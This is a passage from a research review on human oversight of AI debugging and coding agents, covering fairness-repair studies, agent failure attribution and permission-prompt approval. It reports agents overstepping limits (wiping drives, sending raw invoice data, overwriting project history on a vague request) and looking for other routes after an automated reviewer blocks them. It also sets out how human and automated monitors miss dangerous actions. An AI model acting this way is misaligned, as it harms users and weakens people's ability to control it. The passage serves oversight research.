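The user study had ten participants, eight graduate students and two software engineers. Each used D-BIAS and an imitation of an automatic tool, which the researchers had set up to match the fairness and accuracy of D-BIAS at its best. This was a sensible way to isolate people's opinions of the tools, but it meant the study could not compare their results. Participants rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and how well they understood the process, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding.

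The accountability rating came from questions such as whether the system or the participant's own input deserved the credit or blame for the result, so it measures how responsible people felt. One participant said, "It feels like I have a say." A company can't conclude from the rating that anyone would be held responsible for a bad repair.

### Deciding which links are unfair

Ghai and Mueller kept the link from hours to income because they considered it socially desirable for people who work more to earn more. They deleted the link from gender to hours, which they considered undesirable. Someone else might argue for keeping both links because people choose their hours, or against both because women do more unpaid care. The data can't settle this disagreement, so fairness is one of the strongest cases for human judgement in debugging.

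A graph can still make the disagreement more precise. In admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, 44% of men and 30% of women got in. Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into, and after researchers accounted for this, they found a small bias in favour of women. Judged by a parity measure alone, the university would seem to have discriminated against women. With a graph, people can ask separately whether admissions staff treated women unfairly and whether something unfair steered women towards those departments.

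The same controls can make a dataset less fair. When Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of the links from gender to marital status and from marital status to income, the share of women with high incomes fell to 1% and the gap widened to 37 points. They recommend choosing the user carefully and checking the log of changes. The log can show who deleted a link, but its reader may disagree with the user about whether the link was unfair.

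Even a well-meaning user may not represent the people the model will be used to assess. AdaTest's users were much worse at writing statements for the other political side than for their own. An approver who has never been refused a loan may similarly misjudge what matters to applicants.

### What happened when lay people gave feedback

One response is to ask many people without specialist training. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) gave 388 people 20 minutes each with a model that decided on loan applications. The model discriminated against foreigners, with a disparate impact of 0.718. Participants could mark decisions as fair or unfair and change how much each attribute counted. Most had some experience of programming, statistics or AI, so they weren't typical loan applicants.

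The researchers averaged everyone's changes and applied them to the model, which raised the ratio to 0.814, just above the legal threshold. But individually, of the 230 people who changed any weights, 115 improved the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and 115 made it worse, to 0.63 on average. A bank that picked one of them at random as its approver would have had an even chance of making the model less fair by this measure.

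The people who improved the ratio may not have been trying to. The weight they gave nationality didn't differ significantly from the weight given by people who made the ratio worse. The two groups differed in how they weighted other attributes, including credit risk and the type of loan. Many participants said they judged fairness by whether the applicant could afford the loan. The study also tested only one measure for one attribute.

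Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, used more measures in two further studies of loan decisions. When a participant marked a decision as unfair, the software reversed it and added it to the training data. In the first study, 58 people gave feedback without seeing its effect. In the second, 66 people each had a model that retrained as they worked, and they could see how its fairness changed. The researchers also retrained one shared model on everyone's feedback. This table gives its accuracy and the ratio between the lowest and highest approval rates for each attribute, where 1 means equal rates:

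| Shared model | Accuracy | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, before | 66.6% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| First study, after | 65.0% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Second study, before | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Second study, after reversed decisions | 69.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Second study, after reversed decisions and new weights | 68.0% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

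The first group's feedback improved all three ratios slightly, but each stayed below 0.8. In the second study, reversing decisions improved only the ratio for marital status. With the participants' new weights added, all three ratios got worse and the one for gender fell below 0.8. Seeing the measures therefore didn't ensure better ratios, but the table can't show whether it made people's feedback worse, because the studies used different training data.

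The participants may have had other goals. When Taka and colleagues asked the second group what fairness meant, 31 chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, 25 chose not putting protected groups at a disproportionate disadvantage, and nine chose treating similar people alike. So the researchers also measured how often a decision stayed the same when they changed only the applicant's gender, marital status or age. Feedback made decisions more consistent in four of six comparisons, by at most 2%.

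The measures conflicted in practice too. In the second study, the software trained a separate model for each person. In these models, the average gap in error rates between age groups narrowed by 5–7%, but the ratio of the groups' approval rates fell by 6–7%. Many participants also said they had too much information and too little time. The researchers suggest allowing at least an hour.

Showing people a model's bias might instead help them make fairer decisions themselves. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole in fictional cases based on COMPAS. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts. The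 average difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 26.6 points alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with charts added, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. But participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in the three conditions, and fewer decisions produce larger differences by chance. People with a 60% chance of being right in every case, whatever the candidate's race, would show average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from this, but the study's results are so close to those chance differences that they are weak evidence for the charts. Participants also found the version with charts the hardest to use.

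People who face such decisions can also help choose the measure, rather than react to one that researchers have picked. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people with no background in AI described what fairness in credit ratings meant to them. With help from the researchers and a prototype tool, they turned their ideas into tests that software could run on a model, and set how much unfairness they would accept. One participant's test measured how often the model gave good ratings to foreign workers who were good credit risks despite having paid late in the past. Other rules were about the process, such as not letting gender count at all.

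The study was about how people define fairness, so it doesn't show whether a model repaired to meet their tests would be fairer. It does suggest that, unlike in D-BIAS, affected people could set the target and engineers could look for a repair that meets it. Someone would still have to decide what to do when two people's tests conflict.

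## AGDebugger: developers rewind and edit the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to search the web or run code. When an agent fails, the cause may be one bad decision among dozens. AGDebugger lets a developer return to an earlier point in the agent's work, change what happened there and rerun the agent from that point. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) present the tool in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*.

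### Why agents are hard to debug

Epperson and colleagues worked with Magentic-One, a team of five agents. The Orchestrator plans and instructs the other four, which browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The researchers chose two questions that the agents consistently got wrong. One asked how many at bats (official turns at batting) the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The other asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 71 messages on the first question and 90 on the second, and each log was over 6,000 words long.

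An agent's early error can affect many later steps before anyone notices it. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was calculating a reimbursement. At step 26 it misread a grade of B as an A, so at step 75 it applied the full allowance instead of 80%, and at step 83 it entered too large an amount. A developer who read only the last few steps would see the wrong amount but not the reason for it.

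A rerun may also go differently, because language models choose their words partly at random. For *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) watched 12 professionals debug ordinary software. The professionals typically started by reproducing the bug and finished by checking the fix. With an agent, a bug may fail to reappear even though nobody has fixed it. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, chance or something in the agent's surroundings.

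### What developers asked for

Before building AGDebugger, the researchers interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built teams of agents. The developers saved all the messages to a text file and read it after the run. They wanted to interrupt agents that were going wrong, return to the last point where the agents were making progress, and try again with a better plan. Two asked for breakpoints, which pause a program so a developer can inspect it.

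The developers also found it slow to test changes. After rewriting a prompt or adding a tool, they had to start again from the first message and wait for the agents to reach the point of failure. The error might not recur, so they had to repeat the run several times. All five had used the same framework, AutoGen, and two were core contributors to it, so developers who use other frameworks may have different needs.

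### How rewinding works

The agents send each other messages, which wait in a queue. Before an agent processes a message, AGDebugger saves a checkpoint, a copy of every agent's state. For the web-browsing agent, the Web Surfer, the saved state includes the address of the current page and the position on it. The developer can let the queue run, pause it or step through it one message at a time.

Testing a repair to the baseball question might go like this:

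1. The developer finds a suspicious message, in which the Orchestrator tells the Web Surfer to find the player with the most walks and report his at bats.
2. The developer edits the message so that it tells the Web Surfer to sort the table by walks first and then read the top row.
3. AGDebugger restores the checkpoint from just before that message and puts the edited message in the queue.
4. The agents carry on from there and write all the later messages afresh.
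5. AGDebugger displays the new messages as a separate branch, in a column beside the original. For test questions like this one, it marks whether each branch reached the right answer.

The developer can also return to a checkpoint without editing anything to see whether the agents do better on a second try. Editing a message simulates a repair before anyone builds it, much as the crowdworkers' corrections did in the captioning system. If the clearer instruction works, the developer knows to improve the Orchestrator's planning rather than the Web Surfer.

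A checkpoint leaves out some information, such as the scripts running on a web page, and AGDebugger can't restore the state of the website's servers. Epperson and colleagues settled for returning the agents to roughly their earlier state and letting them reassess the situation before continuing.

Effects outside the system are a bigger problem. If an agent has sent an email, rewinding won't unsend it, and the rerun might send a second one. Epperson and colleagues suggest safeguards such as checking irreversible actions before the agent takes them. Permission requests, which the next section covers, are one way to do this.

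### What people did with it

The study had two parts and 14 participants, all from Microsoft. In the first part, six people looked for the errors in two failed runs. They had 15 minutes for each run, and used AGDebugger for one and a version without rewinding or the overview of branches for the other. Their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions, though five of the six preferred the full tool. On average they read for about 10 minutes before making their first edit, which left little time to learn anything from rewinding.

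In the second part, eight other people each had 30 minutes to steer one of the failed runs to the right answer. They received a summary of the errors that the first group had found. They made 24 edits, of three kinds:

| Kind of edit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table by walks before reading it |
| Simpler instructions | 5 | Find the player, without also asking for his at bats |
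| A different plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with baseball statistics |

Two of the eight got the agents to the right answer. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the plan so that the agents would sort a table first. Both edited messages near the beginning. Later edits seemed to have less effect, possibly because the agents gave more weight to the many earlier messages than to the edited one.

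Knowing how the agents worked also helped. Some participants told the Web Surfer to visit three websites, but it could handle only one task per instruction. Nobody changed the agents' prompts or settings, apparently for fear of breaking something.

Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. The agents sometimes seemed to ignore it, and sometimes an effect appeared only several messages later. One person resorted to typing instructions in capital letters. A successful rerun could also be luck. If each rerun had a one in twelve chance of succeeding without the edit, 24 reruns would produce two successes on average. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, since the agents had consistently failed these questions before. To rule it out, the researchers would have had to run each case many times with and without the edit, which they recommend for future tools.

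Participants gave the rewind feature an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. But nobody in the second part worked without AGDebugger, so the study can't show whether two successes out of eight is more than people would manage with ordinary logs.

The study doesn't measure lasting improvement either. Editing a message fixes only that run, and the Orchestrator could write the same vague instruction in the next one. For a lasting fix, a developer would have to change the agent's prompt or tools and then test it on other tasks. The study's two questions come from the GAIA benchmark, on which the best agents scored about 35% at the time, and today's agents are much stronger.

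A later study, Hutter and Pradel's *AgentStepper* (2026), did compare a debugger with plain logs. Their tool steps through the work of coding agents and records how the code changes after each action. Participants had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the programs that run such agents. They succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts with logs (17%) and in 6 of 10 with AgentStepper (60%). One agent had received a message that its edit had succeeded, although the code hadn't changed, and the tool's record of changes made this easy to see. Because participants studied recorded runs, the improvement came from a clearer display rather than from pausing or editing. The researchers didn't ask anyone to repair the bugs.

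### How software finds the faulty step

People spend much of their debugging time reading, so researchers have tried to have language models do it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, first had to define what the model should look for. They call a step a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

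decisive step = the smallest t for which Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure by reading the logs and checking the websites that the agents had visited. They did not rerun the systems, so the labels are their judgements about what would have happened if that step had been different.

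Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the error in a log. The model could read the whole log at once, judge one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or say which half of the log contained the error and keep halving until one step was left. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time. Judging one step at a time named the right step most often, but only 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log found the right step less often than random guessing would have.

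Identifying the right agent is much easier than identifying the right step, because an agent may act dozens of times in one run. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.77% of runs by hand-built systems but the right step in 6.90%. That accuracy would be little help to someone debugging a single run. Across many runs, though, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, so a developer would at least know where to start.

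Newer methods trace how information passes from step to step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to link each step to the earlier results and instructions it used. The model then flags suspicious steps, traces their causes and effects, and predicts which correction would have made the run succeed.

In one run, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five. The right answer was six. The table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent had put the eleventh film in the top ten instead. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, which matched the human label.

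### How accurate the diagnosis is

Accuracy has risen since 2025. *FALAT* (2026), which also follows the dependencies between steps, reports separate results for the hand-built systems in Who&When, which have the longest runs.

| Method and date | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT*, June 2026 | Who&When, hand-built systems | 73.0% | 29.1% |
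| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When Pro, text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The two figures in the first row come from different methods, and better models alone don't explain the improvement. When Deng and colleagues simply showed the whole log to GLM-5.2, the model behind their best results, it found the right step only 17.9% of the time.

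The 80.3% in the last row is high mostly because the test is easier. According to *CatchBench* (2026), Who&When Pro consists of 12,326 runs that its developers made to fail by inserting errors. This makes the labels more reliable, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The simple method that scored 17.9% on Who&When scored 69.7% on the text runs in Who&When Pro.

DeFA can still be useful when it narrowly misses the labelled error. Its answer was within three steps of the error in 71.7% of the Who&When runs, so a developer could read a few messages instead of the whole log.

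Agents that work with images are harder to diagnose. Zhao and colleagues tested how well five models diagnosed 270 failed runs by agents that operated computers or simulated robots. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for inspecting the run, scored 45.5 out of 100 overall, with 75.7 for citing evidence but only 39.3 for locating the error. Its accounts of how errors spread scored 84.9 for being consistent with the record, but only 15.0 for identifying the same events as the human annotators. A developer who approves a diagnosis because the explanation is convincing could easily approve a wrong one.

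People find the task difficult too. The three Who&When experts spent 84 hours on their labels, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models labelled 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, and 384 needed manual review. Some of the software's apparent errors may therefore be cases where the right answer is debatable.

*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement between human annotators. For 204 failed runs, two annotators independently chose the same step 85.8% of the time. But the annotators, all members of the research team, could see the software's diagnosis as they worked, which may have made their answers more similar.

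### CUADebug: from diagnosis to rerun

CUADebug repairs the work of agents that use a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. In one of its test cases, an agent had to total monthly sales in a spreadsheet and draw a line chart. At step 21, the agent assumed the chart type "Points and Lines" was already selected when the screen showed "Points Only", so the finished chart had no lines.

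The process has five steps:

1. Diagnose: a language model works backwards from the end of the run. For each step it inspects, it sees the agent's action and reasoning, with screenshots from before and after. It looks for the earliest step that introduced a new mistake.
2. Report: the model names the step and the type of error, cites evidence and proposes a correction. For the chart, a correct report would name step 21 and recommend selecting "Points and Lines" before continuing.
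3. Restore: software replays the original actions up to the restart point.
4. Rerun: the agent receives the report and continues. Its instructions are to clear up any leftovers from the failed attempt before applying the correction.
5. Check: the benchmark's own test decides whether the task is now complete.

The main experiment used 144 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The diagnosis that guided the reruns came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found the exact step in 29.2% of cases and came within two steps in 47.9%. The agent then tried each task again, either from just before the faulty step or from where the original run had stopped, after 50 steps. These are the shares of failed tasks it completed:

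| Information for the agent | From before the faulty step | From step 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the failed run only | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| The same, with instructions to find its own mistake | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| Machine diagnosis | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Machine diagnosis and lessons from earlier failures | 29.9% | 25.7% |
| Human diagnosis | 31.9% | 29.2% |

The main result is the rise from 13.9% to 29.9%, but the reruns behind both figures weren't fully automatic, because they started from the step that people had labelled as the restart point. In that column, only the plain machine diagnosis (28.5%) used a step chosen by the software. The second column is a fairer comparison because every rerun started from the same place.

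Even there, the diagnosis may not account for all of the gain. In the reruns with a machine or human diagnosis, extra software also described the screen to the agent after each action. In addition, 19 of the 144 tasks were impossible by design, and the agent should have reported this instead of trying them. If the diagnosis told the agent that such a task was impossible, the agent could succeed almost immediately. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from these tasks.

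Reruns can also introduce new errors. A model reviewed 144 reruns that used the machine diagnosis and lessons. It judged the original error fixed in 67, but found a new critical error in 43 of those. That leaves only 24 repairs without a new critical error, yet the agent completed 43 tasks, so the reviewing model may have been too strict.

A correct diagnosis often isn't enough for an agent to complete its task. Zhao and colleagues gave five models the human diagnosis of each of 270 failed runs and restarted the runs just before the error. The models completed 30.9% of the tasks when the diagnosis included only the step and type of error, and 31.9% when it also included evidence and consequences. One agent that was supposed to move a plum had wrongly chosen a plate, and it moved the plate again after reading the diagnosis. Another corrected its original mistake and fetched the right can,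 but then put it in a drawer instead of on the counter. The researchers didn't rerun the tasks without a diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the diagnosis helped.

### Whether a developer improves the repair

None of these studies compares automatic repair alone with repair that a developer has approved or edited. People made all the repairs in the AGDebugger study, while in the CUADebug and Fine-MFA experiments the agent acted on repairs that nobody had reviewed.

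The nearest comparison is between the machine and human diagnoses in CUADebug. When the agent restarted from before the faulty step, it completed 41 of the 144 tasks with the machine diagnosis and 46 with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance. From step 51, it completed 31 with the machine diagnosis, 37 when it also had lessons from earlier failures, and 42 with the human diagnosis. The annotators could see the software's proposal, so their diagnosis may partly be a corrected version of it. But two researchers examined every failure and discussed their disagreements, which is more care than most developers would take over an approval.

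Deng and colleagues did test for lasting improvement, by feeding DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions for an agent. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone. They didn't test whether having a developer review the lessons would have helped further. Huo and colleagues warn that lessons learned this way can be wrong or contradict each other, and they list when people should step in as one of the field's open problems.

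## Coding agents: what happens when people must approve every step

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software by reading and editing files and running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Before a step that could do damage, many products show the user a permission prompt with buttons to allow or refuse the step. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

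Most of the evidence on people approving machine-proposed changes comes from coding agents. It is relevant to any debugging tool that edits a system after the user confirms, as the DFKI design would. But a coding agent may ask about dozens of small steps in an hour while the developer is busy with something else. A debugging tool would propose a few repairs to someone who had sat down to judge them, and the user could usually retest and undo a bad one. Fatigue should therefore be less of a problem in debugging tools, but proposals that don't show their effects are a problem in both.

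### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a share b of all proposals is harmful. The reviewer rejects harmful proposals with probability s and good ones with probability f. Then:

share of proposals that are harmful and pass = b(1 − s)

share of proposals that are good and lost = (1 − b)f

If 5% of 1,000 proposals are harmful (b), and the reviewer rejects 60% of the harmful ones (s) and 10% of the good ones (f), the reviewer stops 30 harmful proposals and lets 20 through. The reviewer also rejects 95 of the 950 good proposals. About three in four rejections are therefore mistakes, even though this reviewer is much better than a coin toss at telling harmful proposals from good ones.

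Companies rarely publish how often users reject harmful proposals or how often they reject good ones, but Anthropic has published the share of permission prompts that users accept in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These figures can't prove that users click without reading, though many people take them as proof, because the acceptance rate also depends on how many proposals are harmful. If only one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9%. If 5% are harmful, users who reject 3% of all proposals catch at most 60% of the harmful ones, and they catch that many only if they never reject a good one.

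### What fatigue does to s

Anthropic measured how often people reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated review, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

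This is how many of the 50 harmful proposals in the example would pass at each of these rates:

| Reviewer | s | Harmful proposals that pass, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 60% | 20 |
| Testers early in a session | about 17% | about 42 |
| All testers | 13.6% | about 43 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | about 48 |
| Auto mode | 89% | about 6 |

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, which could explain part of the drop. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of the gap between the testers and the software, because it is so large.

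If care declines with every request, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer who can do 25 reviews before tiring (C = 25) catches every dangerous action in those reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Out of 125 actions, the best policy sent 64% to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

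This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it shows only that such a limit could exist. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands early in a session.

### Why people stop reading

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as wiped drives. The others demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it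 allows everything in that script to run.

In most of these 105 cases, then, nobody looked at the action. The reports can't show how often human review fails, because people seldom report when an approval prompt prevented an accident.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Sensibly, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These figures are self-reported, and people are probably less careful than they say.

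Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to take more care than others when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance.

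Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. A survey can't show what causes this difference, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone make people careful. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were more careful with four of the seven types of action.

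### Deciding in advance with standing rules

People can avoid constant prompts by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

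One group had to approve every action. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person for approval. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Average result | Approval of each action | Automated review, then approval | Standing rules |
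|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on approvals and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules did worst, mainly because people put off deciding by setting 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every action. The experiment can't show why they were more lenient. The few "never" rules stopped all 31 of the actions they covered.

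The difference between standing rules and approval of each action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between standing rules and automated review did not. Yan also added people to the rules group after the original random assignment. People sometimes accept actions they didn't request. For example, all 31 people in the rules group who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight.

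The second group had to answer 10 prompts instead of 18 but blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Eighteen actions in a day are probably too few for fatigue to matter, so reducing the number of prompts could still help in longer sessions.

### Showing what an action will do

A harmful step can look harmless on its own. In one scenario from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

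The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions about office tasks like this one, and in half of them the action broke the user's instructions. The last two columns of this table apply the results to 1,000 proposals, 5% of them harmful:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time | Harmful ones that pass | Good ones lost |
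|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 28 | 79 |
| The exact file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 22 | 95 |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 16 | 119 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 12 | 135 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") may have helped further, but this is uncertain with only 20 people per group. After adjustment, people who were told the consequence did 7.9 percentage points better than those who saw the full log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

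People also rejected more good proposals as the prompts became more detailed. For every 1,000 proposals, the consequence statement would stop about 15 more harmful ones than the short description, but it would also block about 55 more good ones. This is worthwhile if one harmful action does more damage than about four mistaken refusals, which is often true because an agent can usually try another way. The consequence statement would also double the reviewer's time. Outside the laboratory, people would probably catch fewer harmful proposals, because they wouldn't expect half of the proposals to be unsafe.

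Commands are harder to describe than files, because a command's effect depends on the project. "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but the project's settings determine what it deletes, which could include the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a tool that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. It then gives a reviewer a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer refuses.

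The test used a language model as the reviewer. It included 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroyed a file, and 102 identical-looking tasks in which the command did no harm. When the reviewer saw only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. When it also saw a report of the command's effects, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. Better evidence led the reviewer to stop more harmful commands and block fewer harmless ones, whereas a stricter reviewer blocks more of both.

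Nobody has tested Caper's reports with human reviewers. The idea would suit debugging tools, because software can apply a repair to a copy of the model and retest it before asking for approval. D-BIAS already does something similar by showing users fairness measures for a new dataset before they accept it.

### Asking less often

A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent can reach, so the agent needs permission for fewer actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, but this figure doesn't measure accidents.

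At the measured catch rates, reducing the number of prompts probably won't stop most harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, ten of them harmful and evenly spread, and the reviewer catches 17% of the harmful ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. On average, the reviewer stops 0.8 of the ten. If a sandbox removes 84% of the requests, all of them harmless, the reviewer sees 32 requests and stops 1.7 of the harmful ones, about twice as many, but more than eight still pass.

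Sandboxes also have faults, which played a part in 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, and repeated prompts to run commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off. Even a working sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it.

Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most prompts with one review at the end. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent detected and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. Wu, Chen and colleagues tried YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any safeguard. An undo function can't retrieve a password that has already left the computer, so YoloFS still prompts the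 user before an agent reads sensitive files.

Another option is to ask people to approve a plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The higher rate for plans is encouraging for debugging tools, whose proposals are more like plans than single commands. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they catch more harmful steps. An agent may also depart from its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that a plan accurately described what the agent would do.

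### Automated first review

Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026. A language model checks each risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or outside the user's request. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

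According to Anthropic, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. It's impossible to tell from those 52 whether people would have done better, since some were included because an employee had refused them.

Automated review catches some kinds of harm much more often than others. The 89% in the tester study was for clearly dangerous commands. Wu, Chen and colleagues designed tasks in which a harmless-looking command would run dangerous code, and 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm under auto mode. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so Anthropic's own setup might score differently. When they replaced the built-in review with Caper and changed nothing else, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%.

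Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Wang and colleagues argue that users must stay involved because only they know what they want. Anthropic's analysis of the missed actions partly supports this. In most cases, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't necessarily permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Such mistakes are a good reason to ask users what they meant when a request is unclear, but a much weaker reason to have them inspect every command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes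 changes to production systems themselves.

### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

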